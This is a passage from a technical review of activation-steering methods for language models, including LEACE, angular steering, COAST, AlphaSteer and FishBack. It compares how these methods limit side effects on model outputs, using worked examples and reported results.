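| Affine steering | The average of one group matches that of another | (5, 4), or (3, 4) if already in the target group |
| Norm-preserving rotation to 4 | The readout is 4 and the length is still 5 | (4, 3) |

The minimal-norm edit brings every token's readout to the same value, so its coefficient varies by token. If two tokens have readouts of 1 and 5 and the target is 4, the coefficients are 3 and −1. Adding a fixed vector changes every readout by the same amount, so a coefficient of 2 would move these readouts to 3 and 7, leaving the first short of the target and the second further past it.

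Projecting out a direction v subtracts (v · h)v from the activation h (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026, *MidSteer*). This is the minimal-norm edit that sets the readout to zero. Subtracting twice as much reverses the readout's sign, and Gaintseva and colleagues use this to switch a concept to its opposite. Zero is an arbitrary target, though, and if the readout averages 10 in normal text, setting it to zero is a large disturbance.

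Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, works on a population of activations labeled for whether a concept is present. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. Of the transformations that make these means equal, LEACE has the smallest mean squared change. It whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions, then removes the part that correlates with the concept and undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a concept with two values, this removes at most one direction in the whitened coordinates.

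In the two-valued case the formula simplifies. Let d be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, assumed invertible. Then LEACE turns h into

h − d [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

LEACE moves the activation along d, as projecting out d does, but the distance also depends on the activation's other components. In the table's example, the mean is zero, each coordinate has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The best linear guess of the first coordinate is half of the second, and LEACE replaces the first coordinate with this guess. The average squared change is 1.5, compared with 2 for projection. LEACE can still change an individual activation more than projection does. For example, it moves (0, 4) by 2 units, while projection leaves it unchanged. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the two edits coincide when the activations have zero mean and are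 white.

Accounting for correlations between features can greatly reduce the damage an edit does. *LEACE* reports an experiment that removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with the LEACE method, and to 3.24 with an earlier method that ignores these correlations. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because a language model uses part-of-speech information to predict text. But both methods remove the same linear information, so the gap between them suggests that the earlier method also damaged other information.

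LEACE can still harm a protected capability, for the same reason as the minimal-norm edit in the two-readout example. When it erased gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, a profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add the condition that the covariance between the activations and a protected label must not change. Their solution assumes that, after whitening, the directions that correlate with the concept and those that correlate with the label have none in common, which corresponds to ruling out a cosine of 1. They also prove that the extra condition makes no difference to predictions if someone retrains an unregularised linear classifier on the edited activations. The condition does matter in steering, because the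 later layers keep their old weights.

Erasure is often the wrong goal for steering. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, point out that a model that cannot distinguish toxic text from harmless text might produce more of the toxic kind. Their affine steering changes only the activations of the unwanted group, so that their average matches the desired group's. If the averages differ by Δ, the mean squared change must be at least |Δ|², and adding Δ to every unwanted activation achieves this minimum. This justifies the standard difference-of-means vector only as a way to correct the group's average, since individual activations can still end up far from any particular target. Singh and colleagues also derive a version that matches the groups' covariances, which requires stretching the activations as well as shifting them.

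Norm-preserving rotation is motivated by the fact that most current models discard an activation's length before using it. Before each attention part and each perceptron, RMSNorm divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a fixed factor. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, therefore treat direction as what matters and rotate activations within a fixed plane. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes a variant, Spherical Steering, that rotates an activation toward the steering direction itself, but only when the activation sufficiently favours the opposite direction. In the table's example, rotating toward the steering direction raises the readout from 3 to 4 and lowers the other component from 4 to 3.

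RMSNorm also weakens the guarantee of the minimal-norm edit. The edited activation (4, 4) is longer than the original (3, 4), and scaling it back to length 5 gives about (3.54, 3.54), which is what the next layer receives, apart from the fixed factors. The second component stays at 4 in the residual stream, but the next layer receives a weaker version of it and of every other component at right angles to v.

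### What direction and length contribute

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the direction and length of activations separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained probes to detect each concept from the full activation, from the activation scaled to length one, and from its length alone. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the accuracies were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. The information about these concepts is in the direction, since across all models and datasets, removing the length changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point, and probes that used only the length stayed close to chance.

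They then steered every token at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. Two of their methods bring each activation to the same cosine with the steering direction. One rotates the activation and keeps its length, while the other adds as much of the steering direction as necessary and lets the length grow. For an activation that starts at right angles to the steering direction, adding increases the length by about 5% at a target cosine of 0.3 and by 40% at 0.7. At high cosines, rotation damaged fluency and general knowledge much more than adding did, even though both methods produced activations that pointed in the same directions.

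To isolate the effect, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated the activations and then multiplied them by a constant. They measured target-task performance and perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the change in target-task performance in percentage points.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Task change, original length | Task change, length × 1.2 |
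|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

The extra length nearly halves perplexity at a cosine of 0.7. But perplexity is still more than 80 times the model's normal level, and the target task improves less than at 0.3, where length makes almost no difference. Length therefore matters mainly at strengths too high to be useful. When Aparin and Gaintseva added one fixed vector to all tokens, restoring the original lengths afterwards also changed little.

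One suggestion is that an activation with a larger norm has more capacity for information besides the steered concept. This is hard to reconcile with RMSNorm, because multiplying an activation by 1.2 does not change the next layer's normalized input. The multiplication does make later layers' additions smaller relative to the total, which may limit the damage when those layers respond badly to an unusual input.

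Aparin and Gaintseva also tested changes to the components that a minimal-norm edit leaves alone. They held the activation's length and its cosine with the steering direction fixed, and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) toward some other direction. Perplexity rose by a further 15% to 21% for random directions and by 32% to 43% for directions in which activations naturally vary a lot. These figures come from only a few directions of each type, all at a single layer. Arbitrary sideways movement therefore seems harmful, and more so in some directions than in others. The sideways movement in the two-readout example is meant to cancel a known side effect, and Aparin and Gaintseva did not test corrections of that kind.

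## How to tell which dimensions matter

A minimal-norm edit charges the same price for a unit of movement in every direction. To charge different prices, one can replace the squared length |δ|² of an edit δ with δᵀMδ, where the matrix M sets the cost of each direction. If q is the target's readout direction and the readout must change by c, the cheapest edit is

δ = c M⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q)

When M is the identity matrix, this is again the minimal-norm edit. Any other M shifts the edit from directions it penalizes heavily to ones it penalizes less, while keeping the same change in the readout. The difficulty is choosing M, which can be based on the spread of natural activations or on how an edit affects the model's output.

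### The spread of natural activations

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the features that an edit might disturb. If a feature has direction f, the edit changes its readout by f · δ. Averaging the square of this change over all non-target features gives what they call collateral damage:

E[(f · δ)²] = δᵀE[ffᵀ]δ

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the second-moment matrix of the activations, S = E[hhᵀ], is used in place of E[ffᵀ]. If each activation is a sum of feature directions with varying strengths, S gives more weight to features that are strong or frequent, and it accounts for features that tend to occur together. Using S therefore assumes that the features a model uses most are also the ones it needs most. A feature that rarely appears in the sample gets little protection, even if it is important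 when it does appear.

In the erasure example, the activations have mean zero, a variance of 2 in each coordinate and a covariance of 1. If steering must raise the first coordinate by 2, the shortest edit, (2, 0), has a collateral damage of 8 under this weighting. The least damaging edit is (2, −1), with a damage of 6, because lowering the second coordinate partly protects features that depend on the sum of the two.

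Nguyen and colleagues' method, COAST, also keeps the activation's length fixed and requires a particular cosine with the steering direction. If activations of length one are points on a globe with the steering direction at the north pole, the required cosine fixes a latitude, and COAST searches that latitude for the point with the least collateral damage. If S weighted all directions equally, this would be the point nearest the original activation, which a plain rotation toward the pole reaches. COAST starts from that nearest point and moves along the latitude by gradient descent.

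Nguyen and colleagues steered refusal behaviour in four models. For Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, they compared collateral damage with accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each, and found a correlation below −0.9 on all six. They conclude that collateral damage is a reliable proxy for lost accuracy. But each data point is one method at one steering strength, and stronger steering both moves activations further and lowers accuracy, so plain Euclidean length could produce a similar correlation. To show that weighting by S improves on Euclidean length, an experiment would have to compare edits of equal length in different directions.

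The comparison with plain rotation is closer to such a test, because both methods leave the activation's length unchanged and target the same cosine. The table shows percentages averaged over all steering strengths.

| Model | Steering success, rotation | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
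| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |

COAST and rotation perform almost equally well. The most consistent difference is in grade-school mathematics, where COAST scored higher in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. COAST's much larger advantage over adding a fixed vector, up to 20% in accuracy at the same steering success, therefore probably comes mostly from what it shares with rotation. Both methods preserve each activation's length and adapt the target cosine to each activation.

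COAST applied very little of the weighting, so the tie does not show that the weighting is useless. Nguyen and colleagues estimated S from 100,000 tokens of web text at each edited location, scaled it so that its largest eigenvalue was 1, and took a single gradient step of size 0.3. Ignoring the constraints, such a step undoes 60% of the movement along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, but only 0.6% along a direction whose eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller. In most directions, COAST's edit must have stayed close to the rotation it started from.

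### Why large variance can mean opposite things

COAST treats a direction with large variance as harmful to disturb. In research on movement, large variance marks the uncontrolled manifold, where the nervous system leaves deviations uncorrected. Large variance therefore seems to support opposite conclusions about whether a direction matters.

The explanation is that the two fields collect their variance differently. A movement scientist records many attempts at one task and subtracts their average. The variance that remains is mostly noise, and it is large in redundant directions because feedback doesn't remove it there. The activations behind S come from many different texts, and much of their variance reflects what those texts are about. In general,

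total covariance = average covariance within tasks + covariance of the task averages

Movement studies use the first term, while S contains both. Suppose someone reaches for cups in twenty different places. The fingertip's final position may vary by 20 centimetres across the cups but by only half a centimetre across repeated reaches for the same cup. Pooling all the reaches would make the fingertip look like the most variable part of the arm, even though it matters most. Both readings can therefore be right, because variance within a task can indicate redundancy and variance across tasks can indicate information.

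For a language model, the closest equivalent of repeated reaches might be many paraphrases of a prompt that all call for the same next token. Differences among their activations would be a sign of redundancy, at least for that token. The analogy is incomplete, because a model's activations on a fixed prompt have no noise for feedback to correct. S also differs from a covariance matrix in that it is not centred, so it heavily penalises a component that has the same large value in every activation, even though that component has no variance.

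For steering, the existing evidence favours COAST's reading. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations, perplexity worsened about twice as much in high-variance directions as in random ones. But a direction's natural variance also determines how unusual an edited activation is. In the example above, the first two coordinates normally rise together, so the most typical way to raise the first by 2 is the edit (2, 1), which the formula gives when M = S⁻¹. COAST's weighting instead favours (2, −1), which is even less typical than the shortest edit. Protecting frequently used features and keeping an activation typical can therefore require opposite movements.

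### Choosing inputs instead of directions

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, protect capabilities with what they call a null-space constraint. They want a model to refuse jailbreak prompts without becoming less useful on benign ones, so they make the edit depend on the activation:

δ = λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix that they fit to data. On benign prompts Δh should be close to zero, and on malicious prompts it should be close to r, a refusal direction computed as a difference of means. To meet the condition for benign prompts, they collect benign activations as the columns of a matrix H_b and find the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ with the smallest eigenvalues. Benign activations have almost no component along these eigenvectors. A projection P keeps only those components, and Δ acts on Ph rather than on h, so that

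ΔH_b ≈ 0

Regularised least squares then fits the rest of Δ so that malicious activations produce r.

This constraint limits which activations AlphaSteer edits, but not the direction of the edit. Because the regression has the same target r for every malicious prompt, its solution always has the form Δh = (a · h)r, where a is nearly orthogonal to all benign activations. AlphaSteer therefore adds the ordinary refusal vector with a coefficient that depends on the prompt. Suppose benign activations use only the first two of three dimensions, with a = (0, 0, 1) and r = (3, 0, 0). At λ = 1, the benign activation (2, 5, 0) is unchanged, while the malicious activation (2, 5, 1) becomes (5, 5, 1). The whole change is in the first dimension, which benign activations use.

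The null space that matters for redundancy is that of the weight matrix applied after the edit. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines the null space of a weight matrix W as all vectors v with Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to an activation h doesn't change W's output, because W(h + v) = Wh. An edit δ with Wδ = 0 therefore changes the activation but not W's output, whereas ΔH_b = 0 means that benign activations receive no edit.

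Choosing which inputs to steer can work very well when the target behaviour is needed on some prompts and unwanted on others. Sheng and colleagues averaged scores from four benchmarks covering instruction following, harmless questions that sound dangerous, and mathematics.

| Model | Unsteered | AlphaSteer | Same refusal vector on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.1 | 67.3 | 29.1 |
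| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 77.6 | 75.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.8 | 62.4 | 2.4 |

AlphaSteer also blocked between 92% and 98% of jailbreak attempts, averaged over seven kinds of attack. These scores are weak evidence about the side effects of r itself, because the edit is nearly absent on the benchmark prompts and a refusal replaces the answer on malicious ones. Side effects are harder to avoid when reducing sycophancy. If a user proposes a wrong solution to an equation, the model needs to be less sycophantic and still good at algebra in the same reply.

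The protection also depends on how well the benign sample represents later use. Sheng and colleagues tested another method, CAST, which applies a refusal vector only when an activation passes a threshold. It scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks in all three models, and they attribute this to CAST misclassifying the problems as malicious prompts.

### The effect on the next token

The most direct measure of relevance is how much an edit changes the model's output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive a matrix M from this idea. Let λ now stand for the final vector that the unembedding multiplies, and let w_y be the unembedding row for token y, so that the logit of y is w_y · λ. Then

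log p(y) = w_y · λ − A(λ), where A(λ) = log Σ exp(w_k · λ)

Suppose λ changes by Δλ. Putting these formulas into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL = A(λ + Δλ) − A(λ) − w̄ · Δλ

where w̄ is the average unembedding row, weighted by the model's probabilities. The gradient of A is exactly w̄, so the first-order terms cancel. The leading term that remains comes from the curvature of A, which is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows:

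KL ≈ ½ ΔλᵀHΔλ, where H = E[wwᵀ] − w̄w̄ᵀ

H here is the Fisher information matrix, not the H in the cost-to-go analysis. ΔλᵀHΔλ is the variance of the logit changes, again weighted by the model's probabilities. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, and one logit rises by 0.2 while the other falls by 0.2, the variance is 0.04 and the divergence is about 0.02. If both logits rise by 0.2, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same.

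An edit δ at an earlier layer changes the final vector by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the layers in between. Substituting this gives the pullback Fisher metric G:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

The target is a readout direction β at the final layer, which corresponds to q = Jᵀβ at the edited layer. To find the cheapest edit with q · δ = c, set the derivative of ½δᵀGδ − ν(q · δ − c) to zero, which gives Gδ = νq. The solution is

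δ* = c G†q / (qᵀG†q)

This is the formula from the start of the section with M = G, except that G usually has no inverse, so the pseudoinverse G† takes its place. It ignores the directions that G maps to zero, which make up the kernel of G. (The formula requires q to have no component in the kernel.)

Those directions show what minimal norm contributes. If k is in the kernel, then Gk = 0, and therefore

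(δ* + k)ᵀG(δ* + k) = δ*ᵀGδ*

Since q has no component in the kernel, q · k is also zero, so adding k leaves the target readout unchanged. For a three-dimensional example, let G give the dimensions weights of 9, 1 and 0, in order, and let q = (1, 1, 0) and c = 2.

| Edit | Target readout rises by | Length | Cost ½δᵀGδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), the shortest | 2 | 1.41 | 5 |
| (0.2, 1.8, 0), from the formula | 2 | 1.81 | 1.8 |
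| (0.2, 1.8, 5) | 2 | 5.32 | 1.8 |

The shortest edit has a penalty almost three times as large as necessary. The other two have the same penalty to second order, although one is nearly three times as long as the other. Wang and colleagues choose the shorter of these two, using minimal norm only to break the tie. They have reason to prefer it, because the second-order approximation doesn't guarantee what a large movement in the kernel would do.

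Few directions seem to matter for a single prediction. Wang and colleagues measured the effective rank of G, roughly the number of directions that carry most of its weight. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the median rose from 18 at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11. In two models with 4,096 dimensions, it was between 3 and 6, measured within the 50 strongest directions. These figures are for one prediction in one context. The Jacobian changes from token to token, so many more directions may matter across a text.

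### What the pullback metric gains in practice

Wang and colleagues tested three verb forms, changing "run" into "runs", "running" or "ran". They picked positions in ordinary web text where the model's three most likely next tokens were all relevant verb forms. They then used each method to raise the probability of the target form, relative to the base form, to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They measured off-target KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens except the verb forms in question. They compared two methods only when both reached the same target in the same context.

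The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack. The results cover four layers of GPT-2 Small and an early and a middle layer of each larger model.

| Compared method | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Single prompt pair | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Affine steering | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
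| Best of five existing methods, chosen separately for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is an ablation, a test that removes one component of a method. It is the most informative row for this question because both versions use the same readout direction q and differ only in whether the edit takes G into account. FishBack did better in 80%, 70% and 87% of cases, but the individual results vary a lot. On Llama, the middle half of the ratios runs from 0.90 to 5.13. On Qwen, the version without G reached only 23% to 36% of its targets, depending on the layer, so the figure of 2.45 describes a selected group of cases.

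Wang and colleagues modified δ* for this test because it sometimes made very slow progress toward the target. They fixed the cosine between each step and q at 0.3 in GPT-2 and 0.5 in the larger models, and used G only to choose the sideways part. To first order, each step must then be 3.3 times as long in GPT-2, and twice as long in the larger models, as the shortest step with the same effect on the target. The longer edits still disturbed other tokens less. This is good evidence that length alone is a poor measure of side effects, and that sideways movement in the right direction can help.

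Including the Jacobian in G matters. Wang and colleagues also tried applying the output matrix H directly at the edited layer. In the larger models, this produced edits nearly parallel to q at the early and middle layers, with a median cosine of 0.95, and did not reliably improve on ignoring the metric.

The advantage disappeared about three quarters of the way through the larger models. At those layers, only 1 of 18 comparisons on Llama and 2 of 18 on Qwen were statistically significant, compared with 15 of 17 and 15 of 18 at the early layers. In GPT-2, all 18 were significant at layer 11, the deepest one tested. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the best edit has less room to improve on the shortest one when G's eigenvalues are closer together. If κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, the shortest edit causes at most (1 + κ)²/(4κ) times as much change,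 as measured by G, as the best one. In the three-dimensional example, κ is 9, ignoring the kernel, and the limit of 2.78 equals the ratio between changes of 5 and 1.8. Second, the gain depends on how q is spread over G's eigenvectors. If q lies along just one of them, the shortest edit is already optimal.

The first explanation doesn't fit Llama well, because κ was about 4,000 at the middle layer and 3,900 at the deep one, and either value would allow a thousandfold gain. The second has better support. At the deep layers, the gain in each case correlated with a measure of how q aligns with the metric (0.50 on Llama and 0.62 on Qwen). But the correlation was negative at layer 11 of GPT-2 (−0.41 over 28 cases), and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

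Three verb forms are also a narrow basis for conclusions about steering. Wang and colleagues reply that more concepts could not affect their theorem, which proves that, under the second-order approximation, steering that ignores G never disturbs the output less than steering that uses it. This is true, but the theorem does not establish how large the benefit is for behaviours such as sycophancy. An inflection is visible in a single token, whereas sycophancy develops over whole sentences, and G measures only the effect on the next token at one position. If an edit leaves the next token unchanged but damages information that the model will need twenty tokens later, G does not measure that damage.

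### Directions that natural text never uses

A direction can be inactive in all natural text and still change the output when an edit moves along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a direction dormant. They contrast it with a causally disconnected direction, which varies between inputs but has no effect on the output. Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and then computes

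output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is x. The first hidden dimension is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. If x² averages 1, moving one unit along each dimension does the following damage.

| Dimension | Change in output | Cost under S | Squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (disconnected) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second (dormant) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Third (in use) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

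The spread of activations is wrong for two of the three dimensions, because it penalizes movement that has no effect on the output and does not penalize movement in the direction that affects the output most. The squared change in output, the counterpart of G for this network, is correct for all three. AlphaSteer's constraint does not solve this problem, because the vector r could contain a dormant component on every prompt that receives the edit.

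Makelov and colleagues show that an experiment can easily activate a dormant direction by accident. In activation patching, an experimenter runs a model on one input but replaces part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input. If the model runs on x = 1 and the experimenter patches in the component along (1, 1, 0) from x = 5, the hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as it would if the patch had transferred the input itself. Instead, the patch took the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected dimension and changed the output through the dormant one.

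They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something over, so the next word should be "Mary". They used optimisation to search for a direction in the hidden units of the layer 8 perceptron that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole perceptron slightly strengthened that preference. The disconnected part of the direction had no effect by itself, and the rest removed only 13.5%.

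Steering usually happens in the residual stream, where this problem seems smaller. In GPT-2 Small, each multilayer perceptron maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output. When Makelov and colleagues searched the residual stream after layer 8, they found a direction that removed 140.7% of the model's preference, reversing it on average. Without the part they classified as disconnected, the direction still removed 127.5%.

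Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of axes, since rotating the hidden layer can make (1, 1, 0) the direction that carries the signal. The disagreement is mainly about what a successful patch reveals about how a model works. For side effects, it is enough that the arithmetic shows an edit can change the output through a direction that no natural activation uses.

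G also does not detect every dormant direction. Suppose a later unit responds only when some component exceeds 1, and that component is zero in natural text. The unit's derivative at zero is zero, so G assigns zero effect to a movement of 3, even though it switches the unit on. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes a related case, in which a group of dimensions affects later layers only through its sign. The derivative at 3 is zero, and changing a value from 3 to 8 is harmless, but changing it from 3 to −1 is not. The paper classes an unnatural activation as harmless when the change has no effect on behaviour, and as pernicious when it recruits hidden pathways or triggers dormant changes in behaviour. Because it defines harmlessness relative to a set of inputs, a change that is harmless on one set may not be harmless on another.

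### Directions that the output layer barely reads

A direction can matter even if the output layer almost ignores it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons", which are final-layer neurons whose output weights are large but have almost no direct effect on the logits. They are named after the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is higher when the model is less certain. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding nearly ignores about a dozen of the 768 dimensions, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those.

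Dimensions that the unembedding does not read still affect the output through the normalisation before it, because when one component grows, normalisation shrinks all the others. Suppose the unembedding reads only the first coordinate of (3, 4) after the vector is scaled to length one, which gives 0.6. If an edit adds 3 to the second coordinate, the vector becomes (3, 7) and the reading falls to 0.39. Every logit shrinks by about a third. If there are only two tokens, a logit difference of 2 falls to 1.31, and the probability of the more likely token falls from 0.88 to 0.79. The ranking of the tokens is unchanged, but the model is less confident.

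To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set individual neurons to their average values on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation factor held at its original value. Holding the factor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the change in loss, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

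A measure based on the unembedding alone would therefore classify these directions as redundant. The pullback metric can detect their effect because its Jacobian includes the final normalisation, but only if the activation already has a component in the ignored direction. At (3, 4), a small change in the second coordinate changes the reading in proportion. At (3, 0), the first-order effect is zero, although adding 4 to the second coordinate would reduce the reading from 1 to 0.6. The spread of activations may help show that these directions matter. If entropy neurons are often active, activations in natural text will vary along the directions those neurons write to, and S will penalise changes in them even though the unembedding ignores them.

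Side effects of this kind are easy to miss in testing. Entropy neurons rarely change which token is most likely, so an edit that cancelled their contribution could make the model overconfident while leaving multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged. Stolfo and colleagues found that neurons that lower confidence make predictions worse when the model is right and better when it is wrong. In repeated text, where a model tends to predict that a sequence will continue as before, entropy neurons hedge against confident mistakes.

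## The argument from motor control to language models, premise by premise

The formula gives the smallest edit under a given weighting of directions, but it doesn't determine which weighting to use. Motor control provides a basis for choosing one, since a direction there matters to the extent that moving along it changes the cost-to-go. The argument for applying this idea to steering has four premises.

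1. The activations are a state, the remaining computation is the system under control, and the edit is the control.
2. We can write what we want from the steered model as a cost.
3. Some directions are redundant under that cost.
4. Intervening has a price of its own.

If all of these hold, steering should correct only the deviations that raise the cost.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to draw this link, although steering researchers often borrow from control theory. *LiSeCo* (2024) treats steering as an optimal control problem and makes no change when an activation already lies within set bounds. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) builds on that method to control which language a model writes in. The nearest comparison with bodies is in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026),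 which likens a model's tolerance of steering to passive dynamics in animals, such as the dead trout whose body swims upstream in turbulent water. That comparison is about what later layers do without any controller, so it differs from the minimal intervention principle, which describes what a good controller leaves uncorrected.

### A state without motor noise

Skifstad and colleagues write a steered model as a control system in which each layer is a time step:

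z_{k+1} = φ_k(z_k) + u_k

Here z_k is the activation entering layer k, φ_k is everything the layer does to it, and u_k is the edit. The later layers respond to the edit as an arm responds to a motor command. A model is easier to control than an arm in one respect, because an edit can push an activation in any direction, while muscles can pull a limb in only some directions.

However, the case for feedback in movement relies on uncertainty. Todorov and Jordan list an uncertain starting state and commands with uncertain effects among the conditions under which feedback control is optimal. In a language model, an experimenter can read an activation exactly, and the same activation and context always produce the same logits, apart from rounding.

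Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the rounding by running the same texts in batches of 4, 8 and 16, which can change the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the batch size moved activations by about 1% of their length. In 32-bit arithmetic, at least 99.9% of the activations at the end of the prompt were identical to the last bit in two of the three models. The 1% shift changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by token 20 a quarter of the runs were on different tokens. But this noise has no consistent direction, barely grows from layer to layer, and is present with or without steering. Rounding therefore doesn't provide one of the two reasons for leaving redundant deviations alone in muscles, which is that a larger command brings more noise.

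Effort, the other reason, would be sufficient by itself, so the missing noise mainly puts more weight on the fourth premise. Steering also has its own counterpart to motor noise, which is error in the steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the activation differences for individual examples agree with their average more closely for some behaviours than for others, and that steering works better where they agree more. The vector is therefore an estimate v + e, where e is an error. Adding the estimate with coefficient α also adds αe. If e is zero on average, this raises the expected cost by about

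½α² E[eᵀHe]

where H is the Hessian of the cost-to-go. The penalty grows with the square of the coefficient, just as the penalty for muscle noise grows with the square of the command. But muscle noise differs from one movement to the next, while e stays the same each time anyone uses the vector, so its effects do not average out over many replies.

The text is also uncertain, because someone who builds a steering vector in advance does not know which prompts it will be used on. Skifstad and colleagues suggest treating the random choice of each token as a disturbance. The long-term use of a steering vector is therefore a better match for a noisy arm than a single forward pass, which may be a poor one.

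### Writing down the cost

A person reaching for a cup has one goal, but a model steered to be less sycophantic should also keep all its other abilities, which nobody has ever listed.

One way to avoid this problem is to use the unsteered model as the standard. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, defines a loss with three terms: the error in the target behaviour, the average change in output on a set of prompts that the edit should not affect, and the mean squared length of the edit. The second term usually compares next-token distributions, so it requires only sample prompts, not a list of abilities. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) combined similar terms earlier, and counts an intervention as faithful if it affects only the answer tokens.

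For small edits, we can write a cost of this kind with readouts. Let q be the target's readout direction, c the required change, and p₁, p₂ and so on the protected readout directions, all at the edited layer:

C(δ) = (q · δ − c)² + μ Σ (pᵢ · δ)² + λ|δ|²

If every method has to change the target by exactly c, the best edit is the one from the earlier formula, with

M = μ Σ pᵢpᵢᵀ + λI

With μ = 0 this is the minimal-norm edit, so an optimal controller would choose that edit if only the target and the size of the edit mattered. In the two-readout example, where the cosine was 0.6 and the required change was 2, setting μ equal to λ gives the edit (2, −0.59). This edit moves the protected readout by 0.73, while the minimal-norm edit moves it by 1.2.

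Zhang's multiple-choice and refusal experiments do not penalize off-target change or separately limit the edit's length. In the multiple-choice experiments, the average divergence on 32 other prompts ranged from 0.11 to 0.58, depending on the subject and the method. For scale, shifting the probabilities of two options from 50–50 to 90–10 gives a divergence of about 0.51. Zhang's threshold for good preservation was 0.001, and no run met it. The lowest average in the refusal experiments was close to that threshold, but this means little because those edits never reached their target.

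Choosing the weights μ and λ is also a problem, though not only for language models. Skifstad and colleagues tune theirs empirically, much as Liu and Todorov did for reaching. A cautious experimenter can't simply protect everything, because every added cost term competes with the others, as in trajectory tracking. Protecting a readout that nobody needs can worsen control of the target or of a readout that somebody does need.

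This premise is true only in a limited sense. We can write a cost function for a chosen target and sample of prompts, but an edit that minimises it can still damage an ability the sample doesn't test.

### How long a direction stays redundant

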